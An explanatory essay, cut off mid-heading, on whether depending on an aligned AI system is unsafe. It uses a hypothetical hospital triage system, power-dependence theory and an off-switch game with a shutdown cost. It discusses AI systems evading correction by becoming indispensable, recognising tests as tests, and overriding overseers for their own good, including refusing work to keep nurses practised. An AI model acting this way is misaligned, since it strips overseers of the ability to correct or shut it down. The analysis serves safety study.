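# Is human dependence on an aligned AI system a safety concern?

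## What dependence, alignment and correction mean here

People depend on an artificial intelligence (AI) system when losing it would seriously harm them and they have few substitutes. Few would call it safe to depend on a system whose aims conflict with their interests. The dispute is about aligned systems, whose aims match the interests of the people they serve. Some hold that dependence on such a system is harmless as long as the match lasts. Others hold that dependence is dangerous however good the system looks today, because it takes away people's power to correct faults discovered later. The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "depend", "aligned" and "correct", so some of their disagreement is about definitions.

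In a hypothetical city, the hospitals hand triage (deciding which patients to treat first), staffing and drug ordering to one AI system. In the first year, senior nurses can still sort a crowded waiting room, the rota office still has its spreadsheets, and the pharmacists still know whom to ring when a drug runs short. The system works well, and over five years the nurses who learned triage by hand retire, the rota office closes, and nobody updates the written procedures. The city never decides to become dependent, but each step saves money and looks sensible given the steps before it.

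### Dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave an influential definition of dependence in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). In this definition, one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants the goals that the other helps it reach, and falls as those goals become available elsewhere. The cost of the alternatives also counts, so a prohibitively expensive substitute does little to reduce dependence. Emerson specified the direction in which desire for the goals and their availability elsewhere affect dependence, but left how they combine to be determined by observation.

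In the hospitals, the city's dependence on the AI system grows only because patient care and drug deliveries become less available from anyone else. The city wants them as much in year one as in year five. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) uses a similar pair of variables for financial firms, sorting their AI systems by how critical each is to an important service and how easily the firm could carry on without it.

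Emerson's premise is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which he wrote as P<sub>ab</sub> = D<sub>ba</sub>. By power he means the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. It can be observed only when A demands something B would rather refuse.

Emerson was writing about people and groups. When a city depends on an AI system, the powerful party could be the company that supplies it or the system itself. The company can raise its prices, which is a familiar problem of contracts and competition. The system could have power because the city will tolerate more from it in year five than in year one before switching it off. If the system serves the city faithfully, it will make no unwelcome demands, so the city would never see it use this power. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether people should worry about such power.

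According to Emerson, an unequal relation of this kind can become more equal in four ways. The weaker party can want the goal less or find other sources for it, and the stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one or lose its alternatives to it. Hospitals cannot stop wanting triage. They could join with hospitals in other cities so that the supplier had nowhere else to sell, but that would put pressure on the company, and it is hard to see how it would affect the system. That leaves finding other sources of triage. Emerson also described a process that only looks like a remedy, in which the weaker party changes its values until the stronger party's demands no longer hurt. If the nurses come to define good triage as whatever order the system puts patients in, the city will record fewer disagreements with the system but depend on it as much as before.

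Dependence is easy to confuse with frequent use. The system handles every admission in both year one and year five, so a log of its use would look the same in both years, but the hospitals could manage without it only in year one. A hospital might also use the system just twice a year, to find a rare antivenom, and depend on it completely for that if nobody else knows where to get it.

Trust also differs from dependence because it is an attitude, and people can depend on something whatever their attitude towards it. Most philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a broken alarm clock can only disappoint its owner, while a trusted person can also betray them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out that people also depend on chairs and the weather, which on the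 usual view they do not trust. Past a certain point, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less they can be said to trust them. A city that audits every decision its triage system makes may trust the system very little but still depend on it because it has no replacement.

Studies of people working with AI make a related distinction between trust and behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as a user's broad impression of a system, and reliance as accepting or rejecting its advice case by case. People also rely on AI for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time and reducing workload, both listed in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). In the interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied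 on AI more, apparently because asking a machine involves fewer social barriers. Such interviews can show that trust and reliance sometimes differ, but not how often. Students who rely heavily on AI in this sense are still not dependent on it if they could readily go back to their teachers.

Dependence also differs from deference, which means accepting another's judgement in place of one's own. A nurse who always follows the system's ordering defers to it, but she does not depend on it if she could draw up a decent ordering herself. A pharmacist who queries half the system's drug orders, but has no other way to place one, depends on the system without always deferring to it. Writers on AI safety also use "deference" for something much larger. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, full deference means that AI systems do virtually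 all the work of developing their successors, handle outside risks and make the strategic decisions. The essay also allows for partial deference, task by task, and calls for the systems to remain open to correction by some group of humans. Being able to correct the systems would not settle whether those humans could still manage without them.

A related term is "handoff", which *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) uses for two things. One is handing off trust, which means giving AI systems a position in which they could do great harm if they chose. The other is handing off decisions, even if a human still formally signs them. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a hospital lets an AI system make many decisions about patients' health because the evidence suggests it makes them better than the doctors and nurses do. The hospital has also handed off trust, since the system could easily kill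 patients. If the hospital still has a full staff of doctors who could take over the same afternoon, it has made a handoff without becoming dependent.

### Three senses of "aligned"

A system is aligned by stipulation when someone assumes, for the sake of argument, that it serves people's interests fully and permanently. This assumption removes the risk of bad aims, so any remaining problem must lie in the dependence itself. In practice, however, no hospital can buy such a system, or at least no hospital can know that it has bought one.

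A hospital can only have a system that is aligned on the evidence, meaning that tests and use so far have shown no serious fault. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out a judgement of this kind at length in its *Risk Report* (2026). It argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models the report covers. The term roughly means a serious fault in a model's aims that runs through its behaviour and that nobody has found. Some of the supporting claims are weaker on their own. For instance, Anthropic calls it only "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training processes it used produced pervasive misalignment of this unknown kind. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests as tests more often than it believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the case from outside the company in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes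 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. All these judgements are matters of degree, and they apply to particular models at a particular date. Shelby points out that a provider can change the model underneath a service without any interruption that users would notice. After five years of updates, the hospitals' system may have little in common with the one they tested.

An AI system can also be partially aligned. Kokotajlo describes systems that are honest and obedient, and so can be trusted not to seize power, but whose long-term goals differ somewhat from those of the people they work for. He compares them to a candidate for chief executive of a charity who would never lie to the board or resist dismissal, but would take the charity in a direction the board does not want. A partially aligned AI system that plans staffing for a city's hospitals would answer every question truthfully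 and carry out every order. But it might give slightly more weight to short waiting times than the city does, and slightly less to patients with rare diseases. After five years of its staffing plans, the hospitals would have fewer specialists than the city would have chosen.

Much of the dispute depends on which of these senses of "aligned" people mean. Suppose someone says the hospitals lose nothing by giving up the old arrangement, because the system will never need correcting. If the system is aligned by stipulation, this is nearly true by definition. If it is aligned on the evidence, the claim is a prediction. If it is partially aligned, the claim is false from the start, because the city already has reason to overrule some of the system's decisions, although the system's obedience will make them easier to overrule.

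Alignment concerns a system's aims, and a system with good aims can still become unavailable. Shelby's main argument is that a firm can run an accurate, fair and well-supervised AI system and still be badly exposed, because it has no rehearsed way to continue if the provider fails. This is a good reason to keep a fallback even if the system is stipulated to be aligned, since alignment doesn't prevent power cuts or bankruptcies. The two camps, however, disagree about a different reason, which concerns faults in the system itself.

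### Correction and corrigibility

Correction means repairing, retraining, replacing or switching off a system because of a fault. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, trace the need for correction to errors in a system's beliefs, objective or behaviour. The hospital system might hold an outdated belief about how fast antibiotics run out in winter. It might have the wrong objective, such as emptying beds when the city wanted patients cured. Or it might have accurate beliefs and the right objective but still place the same order twice.

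A system is corrigible if it accepts or assists correction and does not manipulate those who would correct it. A corrigible triage system shuts down when the hospital tells it to, and it does not hide its mistakes beforehand or talk the staff out of using the switch. Carey and Everitt define this mathematically for the case of shutdown, and they note that even an obedient system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because people would then have good reason not to shut it down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also includes human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

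How much this matters depends on the kind of correction, because each kind requires something different from people. Switching the system off requires little knowledge. The hospitals need only a well-founded suspicion that something is wrong and someone with the authority to act on it, even if nobody knows the cause. But someone else must then triage patients immediately, so the hospitals rely heavily on whatever backup they have kept.

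Repair and retraining require more knowledge, but they don't always require a reserve. People who can tell good triage from bad without asking the system must find out what is wrong, and the developer must then change the system without breaking something else. The system can keep running during the repair if the fault is a mild one in drug ordering, but if the fault is killing patients, the hospitals must switch the system off first and will need a reserve until the repair is finished.

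To replace the system, the hospitals need another one that can do the work, time to move the records across, and some assurance that the new system does not have the same fault. That assurance is hard to get because a small number of firms supply the most capable models, and Shelby warns that services built on the same model can all fail together. The hospitals need to bring back the old way of working only to cover the gap between systems.

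Shelby's classification distinguishes replacing an AI component from reverting to work without it. A component is "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is "degradable" if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method, such as a manual process, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback. In year one the hospital system is at least degradable. By year five it is irreducible, unless a rival system is available to replace it. The hospitals may still have a binder of triage procedures, but Shelby calls that kind of fallback "fictional". A real fallback needs staff who can still work competently without the AI and who practise doing so.

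### The example in numbers

We set the value of the old arrangement at 0 units a year and measure everything else against it. The working AI system is worth +10. If the hospitals switch it off, the value they get depends on whether the old arrangement is still in place.

| | System working | System switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement survives (year one) | +10 | 0 |
| Old arrangement gone (year five) | +10 | −30 |

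If the hospitals lose the AI system in year one, they can go back to where they started. If they lose it in year five, the arrangement it displaced is gone too and patients keep arriving, so the hospitals fall well below their starting point. The withdrawal loss is how far they fall below that point, which is 0 units in year one and 30 in year five. It does not include the 10 units of benefit they give up in either year.

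The figure of −30 applies to each year that the hospitals spend with neither arrangement, and theory gives some reason to think that this period could be long. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people delegating skills to AI. In the model, how fast people relearn a skill depends on how much of it they still have, so a skill that has fallen close to zero comes back orders of magnitude more slowly than it was lost. This follows from the model's equations, and no one has observed it in a hospital. A city that could hire trained nurses from neighbouring cities would presumably recover faster, unless those cities had adopted the same system.

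The figures are invented, and another city would have different ones. The argument depends only on their order, in which the working system ranks above the old arrangement and the old arrangement ranks above having neither. The middle column of the table is the same in both rows, so a city that tracks only how well its system performs will see no change between year one and year five.

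## The argument that dependence matters only when interests diverge

A city whose hospitals cannot run without an AI system has given a great deal of power to that system, or to the company that supplies it. People who see no harm in this, as long as the system is aligned, usually accept that the power exists. They deny that it makes the city any less safe. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

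1. Dependence gives the other party power over the people who depend on it.
2. Dependence endangers people only through that power.
3. Power harms people only if its holder uses it against their interests.
4. An aligned system has no reason to use its power against the interests of the people who depend on it.
5. Therefore, dependence on an aligned system adds no danger.

Premise 1 is Emerson's claim that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it, and few people dispute it. Premise 2 often goes unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it, because good aims would not protect people from a harm that had nothing to do with anyone's power. Some political philosophers reject premise 3 because they think living under a power one does not control is bad even if its holder never interferes. Premise 4 looks true by definition, but only once someone has specified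 whose interests the system serves and when.

### Support from trust and from trade

The political scientist Russell Hardin defended a view of trust that fits premises 3 and 4 well. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes his definition of trust as "encapsulated interest" from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). On this view, I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason to look after my interests. For example, a fishmonger who wants a customer back next week has a reason not to sell her bad fish today. The customer only has to work out whether he has any reason to harm her, not how much harm he could do.

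This kind of trust is different from control. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, repeats Hardin's example of someone who holds a gun to another person's head and is so certain of that person's interest in obeying that trust becomes irrelevant. The hospitals have a mild form of this control in year one, since they can dismiss the supplier and be no worse off than when they started. If the supplier behaves well that year, the hospitals learn little about how it would behave without the threat of dismissal.

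Hardin's account also poses a problem for the argument. The fishmonger's wish to keep his customer restrains him only because she could buy elsewhere. By year five the hospitals cannot switch suppliers, so the supplier can expect to keep the contract almost whatever it does. The city's dependence has removed Hardin's reason for trusting the supplier.

An AI system that is stipulated to be aligned does not have this problem, because it serves the city's interests whether or not the relationship continues. Some of Hardin's critics similarly argue that much of people's trustworthiness comes from moral character, not from a wish to keep a relationship going. Premise 4 therefore depends on the system's trustworthiness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a property of the one trusted. The city cannot observe that property directly, and it can fully trust a system that does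 not deserve it.

The gains from specialisation also support this argument. People who stop growing their own food, and buy it with wages from work they do better, become both richer and more dependent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of coffee, which reaches customers through the work of farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them acting out of self-interest. Few coffee drinkers could do any of this work themselves. If dependence were dangerous in itself, they would be wrong to rely on these workers.

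But coffee drinkers have two protections that don't depend on the sellers' good intentions. They can walk to another café, so they depend on the trade as a whole and hardly at all on any one seller. The sellers also need their money. Kulveit and colleagues stress that consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI systems did most of the work, people would want coffee as much as before, but the economy would depend less on them. A city with a single triage system and no trained nurses has neither protection. The coffee trade shows that dependence can be harmless when it is mutual or spread over many suppliers, but the city would be relying on the stronger claim that one-sided dependence on a single system is harmless too.

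### Would an aligned system warn people?

A stronger version of the argument relies on the system itself to warn the city about harmful dependence. If becoming dependent would leave the city worse off overall, a system that serves the city's interests and has detected this would tell the city and help it keep its alternatives. In year two, it might report that only four nurses can still run a waiting room by hand, and propose one shift a month without the system. If an aligned system gives no such warning, the city can conclude that its dependence is acceptable. This version also covers dangers that premise 2 ignores, such as power cuts, because a system that served the city's interests would take them into account.

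Tom Davidson makes a similar argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that if developers have solved alignment, the people who run leading states and AI companies will be able to consult truthful assistants far more capable than themselves, which would warn them if they were heading for a catastrophe. He adds that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

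The fact that the system has given no warning should reassure the city only if the system would detect the danger, and part of the danger depends on what other cities do. Suppose each city's system calculates that the triage nurses can safely retire because the city could hire some from a neighbouring city in an emergency. Each calculation is correct while the neighbouring cities still have nurses, but once every city has acted on it, there are none left to hire. Kulveit and colleagues describe the general possibility that society drifts away from what people want even though each AI system does what its own instructions specify. A well-informed system would account for what the other cities were doing, but a hospital that buys a system for triage may never give it their staffing records.

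Davidson expects people to understand slow dangers better as they unfold, and he thinks they could then use powerful AI to respond better than they could today. This seems right for a shortage of nurses, which a survey of the neighbouring cities would reveal. The argument is less reassuring when the fault is in the system's own aims, because the system might not recognise it as a fault.

The warning must also come from a system that works for the people who need it. The company that supplies the triage system earns more if the hospitals have no alternative, so a system aligned with the company might not warn anyone about the nurses unless asked. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on the definition. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. In the online discussion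 of Davidson's notes, one of them described a more common and less demanding standard, under which an AI system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts among those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. A triage system could meet that standard for years while the last trained nurses left. Davidson leaves open whether society would choose to make AI systems truthful, and to give people systems that represent their interests, even if it knew how.

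Even if the system knows about the danger, serves the city, and gives the warning, someone still has to act on it. Some evidence suggests that weaker parties are more trusting than stronger ones. In an article for *Time*, researchers described four experiments on power and trust. In a negotiation, people in the weaker position saw their partners as more trustworthy than people in the stronger position did. In an investment game, weaker players entrusted their partners with more money. The experiments tested trust between people, so applying them to AI is a guess. If the pattern does carry over, a dependent city would be more likely to believe its system's warning, but also more likely to assume that the system will always look after it, and so to see a reserve of trained nurses as a waste of money.

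Even people who believe the warning may have good reasons not to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to firms that give AI more control. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop building skills they expect AI to take over. A student deciding whether to spend years learning triage might accept everything the system says about the shortage and still choose another career. The city could pay her to train, but that would be an expense its neighbours don't have.

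Davidson sketches a scenario in which most people ignore such warnings, as part of the best case he could make for a view he mostly rejects. People increasingly prefer AI systems that play down long-term risks. Truthful systems remain available to those who want them, but everyone else denies that they are more truthful and takes their warnings as an attack. The scenario assumes AI systems that are somewhat misaligned, though not power-seeking, so it is not a counterexample to the argument about aligned ones. But the buyers in it turn down truthful advice they could have had, and people could do the same if every system on sale were aligned.

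An aligned system might avoid this by acting on its own initiative. It could, for example, refuse to triage on Mondays so that the nurses stay in practice. But it would then be overruling the city for the city's own good, and a city that wants to remain in charge has reason to object even when the system is right. If the system instead leaves the decision to the city, it cannot guarantee that any alternative will survive.

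### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same questions to whole societies. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need human labour and thought to run, which forces them to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

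As AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken. A government funded by income tax needs productive citizens, and one that relies on human soldiers runs the risk that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. A government funded by taxes on AI profits and defended by machines would face neither constraint. The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which is funded largely by oil or other outside income and can be less responsive to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over the institutions they live under, and perhaps die out, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

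In Emerson's terms, the state gains power over its citizens because it stops depending on them while they still depend on it. The obvious remedy for lost wages, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, makes this imbalance worse because people then also depend on the government for money to buy food. The paper describes this as shifting the burden from one institution to another.

Davidson is unconvinced that everyone would lose power in this way. He argues that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own capital, which AI systems can invest for them. He accepts that most people could lose influence to a small number of owners, executives and officials, but he does not see why those few would let themselves be pushed aside if they had aligned AI to advise them. His rough guess, after spending a couple of days on the paper, is that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite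 solved alignment are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

In the online discussion of the paper, another critic argued that if each AI system were aligned to its user, the problem would not lead to human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of everyone. People would ask their systems how a proposed form of government would affect them, and would reject any that left all humans powerless. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power, and each could act on that wish without coordinating with the others.

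One of the paper's authors replied that AI is developed and deployed mostly by companies, governments and other organisations rather than individuals, and that these systems will serve the organisation, as the people nominally in charge often do. Britain's tax office, for instance, collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how it does so or where the money goes. Another participant objected that English kings lost their powers through rebellion, and in one case beheading, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift. The objection weakens the example as an illustration of gradual loss of power, but it does not affect the observation that someone can hold formal authority without real control.

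The same author also imagined a user whose AI system accurately warns him that he is losing power and that only a sweeping reform of government would prevent it. The system then declines to help him bring about the reform because doing so might break the law and overseers aligned with the government are watching, so he cannot act on the warning.

A second disagreement was about how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep humans in charge. Another of the paper's authors proposed a contest between two teams, in which only the more powerful team survives the week. The first team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The second gives the same instruction but adds that the humans must stay in charge. The author expected the first team to win, with no humans in control of it. The critic answered that an AI system can compete just as hard while still deferring to humans about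 how the power it gains is ultimately used, so the extra condition is almost no handicap once alignment is solved. If alignment is not yet solved, the second team would have to pause to work on it, but in the critic's view it would need to do so only once, not every week.

The critic's answer works if human control only means deciding how to use the winnings. It works less well if people also want to understand and approve decisions along the way, because waiting for them takes time that the other team does not spend. In the hospitals, the first kind of control would mean setting the goals of triage once a year, and the second would mean having a nurse approve each decision.

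A third author is less sure that personal AI representatives, even fully aligned ones, would solve collective problems in people's favour, because it is unclear whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. In the author's example, several small states in an arms race each have an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways of committing their own side in advance, which could make a settlement harder. Davidson is more hopeful, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they will deal with each other repeatedly, which gives each a reason to cooperate.

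Nobody has observed a society in which AI does most of the work, so both sides are extrapolating. The critics are more persuasive in arguing that some people would keep control if alignment were solved, but that is limited reassurance for anyone who depends on a system somebody else owns. A patient with no shares in the supplier and no seat on the hospital's board could lose all influence over her treatment even if every AI system were perfectly loyal to its user.

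### Three test cases

In the first case, the triage system is perfectly aligned with the city, and a blackout takes it offline or the company that runs it goes bankrupt. Nobody has used power against the hospitals, but they are worse off for being dependent. With the invented figures from the hospital example, if such failures take up 1% of the year, the hospitals lose 0.1 units in year one, which is the benefit they miss while the system is down. In year five they lose 0.4 units, because they also spend that time 30 units below their starting point. This harm comes from unreliability, whatever the system's motives, so it contradicts premise 2, the claim that dependence endangers people only through power.

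Defenders of the argument can reply that any hospital equipment may fail, and that hospitals already know how to plan for it. An aligned system would also recommend a generator and a few trained nurses. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats power cuts as a special danger of AI, but defenders must still narrow their conclusion to say that dependence on an aligned system adds no danger from the system's choices, though it can add a good deal from other causes.

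In the second case, the system serves its owner faithfully but not the hospitals that rely on it. The owner tells it to find out how much more the hospitals would pay at the next renewal. In year one, they would give up at most 10 units a year to keep the system, since without it they would return to 0. In year five, they would give up to 40, because without it they would fall to −30. The extra 30 units are the withdrawal loss, which now lets the owner charge more.

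Here premise 4 is true of the owner but not of the hospitals, because the system has a clear reason to act against the company's customers and none to act against the company itself. The motive is the owner's, and the system only carries it out. The case still fits the view that dependence matters only when interests diverge, since the interests of the owner and the hospitals have diverged. It also shows that the argument excludes many systems that developers would call aligned, because it covers only systems that serve the people who depend on them.

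When the city installed the third system ten years ago, voters wanted shorter waiting times above all. The population has since aged, and most residents would now accept a longer wait to see the same doctor each time. The system still works reliably and cuts waiting times very well, and nobody connected with it wishes the city any harm. But Premise 4, which was true when the city signed the contract, is now false because the system's aims no longer match the interests of the people it serves.

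A system that is aligned by definition would have changed along with the city. A real system might also change if someone told it to. But the city gave up its alternatives while its interests matched the system's, and it does not get them back when those interests diverge. The argument depends on whether interests match at a single moment, but dependence builds up over years and takes time to undo.

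The mismatch could also disappear because AI systems change what residents want, which would be worrying. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, and they expect AI systems to produce a growing share of culture. If residents learned what good medicine is mainly from AI systems that favor short waits, they might come to value short waits too. A survey would then show that the triage system matched their wishes. Davidson thinks people would resist harmful changes of this kind, because those who used AI in ways that helped them flourish would visibly do better and others would copy them. That seems more likely when the harm is easy to see, as with addiction, than when the harm is that people no longer want something they used to value.

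### What the argument establishes

If we stipulate that a system is aligned with the people who depend on it, their dependence adds no danger from the system's choices. Anyone who calls the dependence unsafe must point to another source of danger, such as an outage, an owner with other interests, or a chance that the alignment is incomplete or temporary. The same argument counts against refusing a useful system merely because people would come to need it. People who think being under another's power is bad in itself can still object, but their objection concerns freedom more than safety.

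If the evidence suggests but does not prove that a system is aligned, premise 4 is at best probable. Better tests raise that probability, so the argument supports spending money on tests as well as on reserves, but it does not support treating the remaining chance that the premise is false as zero. If the system is only partially aligned, premise 4 is false wherever the system's goals differ from the city's.

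The hospitals' board knows the system only from tests and use. If it decided that the old rota office was safe to close because the system is aligned, it would be relying on a conclusion that was reached by assuming alignment. The danger added by the closure depends on how likely it is that the tests missed a serious fault, and on how much worse the hospitals would run if they had to switch the system off.

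## The argument that dependence blocks the correction of faults found later

Suppose the hospitals' board closes the rota office, and a year later someone finds a serious fault in the AI system. The board can keep running a system that it knows is faulty, or it can switch the system off and run the hospitals badly. People who worry about depending on a system that looks aligned usually have a choice like this in mind. Their argument goes as follows:

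1. People know that a system is aligned only from evidence, which could mislead them.
2. Some faults appear only after people have adopted the system.
3. Correcting a fault usually means a spell without the system, or with something worse.
4. Dependence makes that spell more costly.
5. People correct a fault only if they expect the correction to cost them less than the fault does.
6. Therefore, people who have become dependent will knowingly live with faults they would once have corrected.

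The argument applies even if the system never hides a fault and shuts down whenever someone tells it to, and even if the people relying on it are reasonably prudent. A hospital board that keeps a faulty system because the wards would collapse without it is making the best choice it has left. If the board made a mistake, it was earlier, when it let the last trained nurses retire.

### Faults that tests miss

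*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) defends a strong version of premise 1. There might be no general guarantee that a complex system would do what it should in all the conditions that matter, even if its surroundings never changed and everyone agreed on what it should do. The argument requires only the weaker claim that the hospitals have no such guarantee today. The developers do not offer one in their own risk assessments, which describe faults as "unlikely".

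In support of premise 2, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe several ways a fault can get past testing. They adapt a hazard analysis method from safety-critical industries that treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits. In one scenario, developers reward a system for something slightly different from what they want, and their tests don't distinguish the two. For example, the developers of the hospitals' system might want the sickest patients treated first but reward it for clearing urgent cases quickly. Both goals could produce the same queue in an ordinary week, and the difference might show only in a bad flu season. In another scenario, the system behaves well in tests because it recognises them as tests.

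Other faults depend on how people respond to a system, so laboratory tests are a poor way to find them. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives the example of a social media algorithm whose short-term effects look innocuous but which changes behaviour more broadly once it is widely used. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, point out that a side effect may also take time to become visible, so a long trial in one hospital and a short trial in fifty could both miss effects that would appear with long use in fifty.

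Late discovery matters little if the alternatives still exist. If nearly every serious fault appeared in the first year, the hospitals would find it while the nurses could still run a waiting room, and premise 4 would apply to few faults. The argument therefore holds only if faults take longer to surface than the old skills take to fade.

### Reluctance to switch off

Barrett and colleagues list an unwillingness to act "due to dependency" among the causes of lost control. The people in charge see that they should take a system offline or restrict it, but do not. The dependence can be operational, because essential services would stop without the system, or economic, because the organisation earns its money with it. It can also be political, when powerful people have invested in the system, or psychological, when managers have staked their reputations on it and find it hard to admit a problem.

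Only part of this is a loss to the city. If the board's chair championed the triage system, switching it off would embarrass her, and she may weigh that alongside the harm to patients. The board could then keep a faulty system even if the city as a whole would gain from switching it off.

Barrett and colleagues produced their list by asking how each part of a control system could fail. The list shows how dependence could lead to a loss of control, but it doesn't count how often this has happened. In their hypothetical example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in private chats. The agent's overseers come to rely on it so heavily that they keep using its output after it makes errors, when they should be changing how it works.

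Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation in this position can keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to the machines, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Some reluctance to intervene would exist even without dependence. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that people may be tempted to keep enjoying a system's benefits when they ought to shut it down. The hospitals have that temptation even in year one, and by year five their dependence has added to it.

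### The off-switch game with a cost of switching off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard mathematical treatment of switching a system off. A robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The action is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Being off is worth 0.

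A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and presses the switch when U is negative. The robot therefore never does worse by waiting, because the human blocks only bad actions. When the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both of its other options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knew exactly what its user wanted might need an off switch, because the user could know some fact that the robot lacked.

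They set the value of being off to 0 "without loss of generality", and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) keeps the same convention. This is harmless for a single decision, because utility has no natural zero point and can be measured from wherever shutdown would leave the human. But the convention hides any change in where shutdown leaves people. In the hospital example, where zero is the value of the old arrangement, shutdown returns the city to zero in year one but drops it to −30 in year five.

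To show that change, replace 0 with −D, where D is the withdrawal loss. Let b be the yearly benefit of the working system and h the yearly harm that a known fault does. Running the faulty system is then worth b − h a year, and switching it off is worth −D. People switch it off only if

h > b + D.

With b at 10, the threshold is 10 units of harm in year one and 40 in year five. Suppose staff discover that the system puts elderly patients too far down the queue, and that this does 25 units of harm a year. Running the system is then worth 10 − 25 = −15. In year one the board switches it off, because switching it off is worth 0. In year five switching it off is worth −30, so the board keeps it, even if every member agrees on the size of the fault and wants the fault gone.

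### What the lost alternative costs

How much this matters depends on how much harm faults tend to cause. Suppose a fault's yearly harm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 units, and the board learns the amount as soon as the fault appears.

| Yearly harm from the fault | Chance, given a fault | Average value, old arrangement intact | Average value, old arrangement gone |
|---|---|---|---|
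| 0 to 10 | 1/6 | +5 (keep running) | +5 (keep running) |
| 10 to 40 | 1/2 | 0 (switch off) | −15 (keep running) |
| 40 to 60 | 1/3 | 0 (switch off) | −30 (switch off) |
| All faults | 1 | +0.83 | −16.67 |

On average, a fault leaves the city 17.5 units a year worse off if the old arrangement has gone than if it survives. The worst faults account for 10 of those units. The board corrects them in both cases, but the city loses much more in the process if the old arrangement has gone. The other 7.5 units come from the middle row, which covers half of all faults. The dependent city sees these faults but tolerates them.

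The city does not know in advance whether the system has a fault. If the chance of a fault in any year is 10%, the surviving alternative is worth a tenth of 17.5 units, or 1.75 units a year. A reserve of practised nurses that costs less than that is worth keeping, even if most years pass without anyone needing it. If the chance is zero, the alternative is worth nothing as a remedy for faults. The view that dependence matters only when interests diverge corresponds to this limiting case of the formula. Strictly, the chance must be zero for mistaken beliefs as well as bad aims, since either could give the board a reason to switch the system off.

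Outages add to the total whether or not the system is perfectly aligned. If there is a 2% chance each year that the system is down for the whole year, and the surviving alternative would save the city 30 units in that event, the expected saving is 0.6 units a year.

On the same figures, adoption is also worthwhile. With a 10% chance of a fault, and leaving outages aside, the system is worth about 9.1 units a year to a city that has kept its alternative and 7.3 to one that has not, compared with 0 before adoption. A fully dependent city would have been better off never adopting the system only if the chance of a fault were above 37.5%. The argument therefore supports adopting a good system and keeping the alternative, if the city can maintain it at a low enough cost, but gives little support to refusing the system.

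In the off-switch game, dependence also gives a well-meaning robot more reason to override people. Take a triage system that serves the city and shares these beliefs about its own faults. Leaving the decision to the board, which will switch it off when that is best, is worth 2.08 units a year more than running regardless in year one, but only 0.33 more in year five, because by then the board will rarely use the switch. The board may also switch off a sound system by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Each such mistake by the board loses 10 units in year one and 40 in year five. On these figures, a system that cared only about the city's welfare would do best to leave the switch in place as long as the board made that mistake less than about 23%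 of the time in year one, and just under 1% in year five.

### Replacing the faulty version

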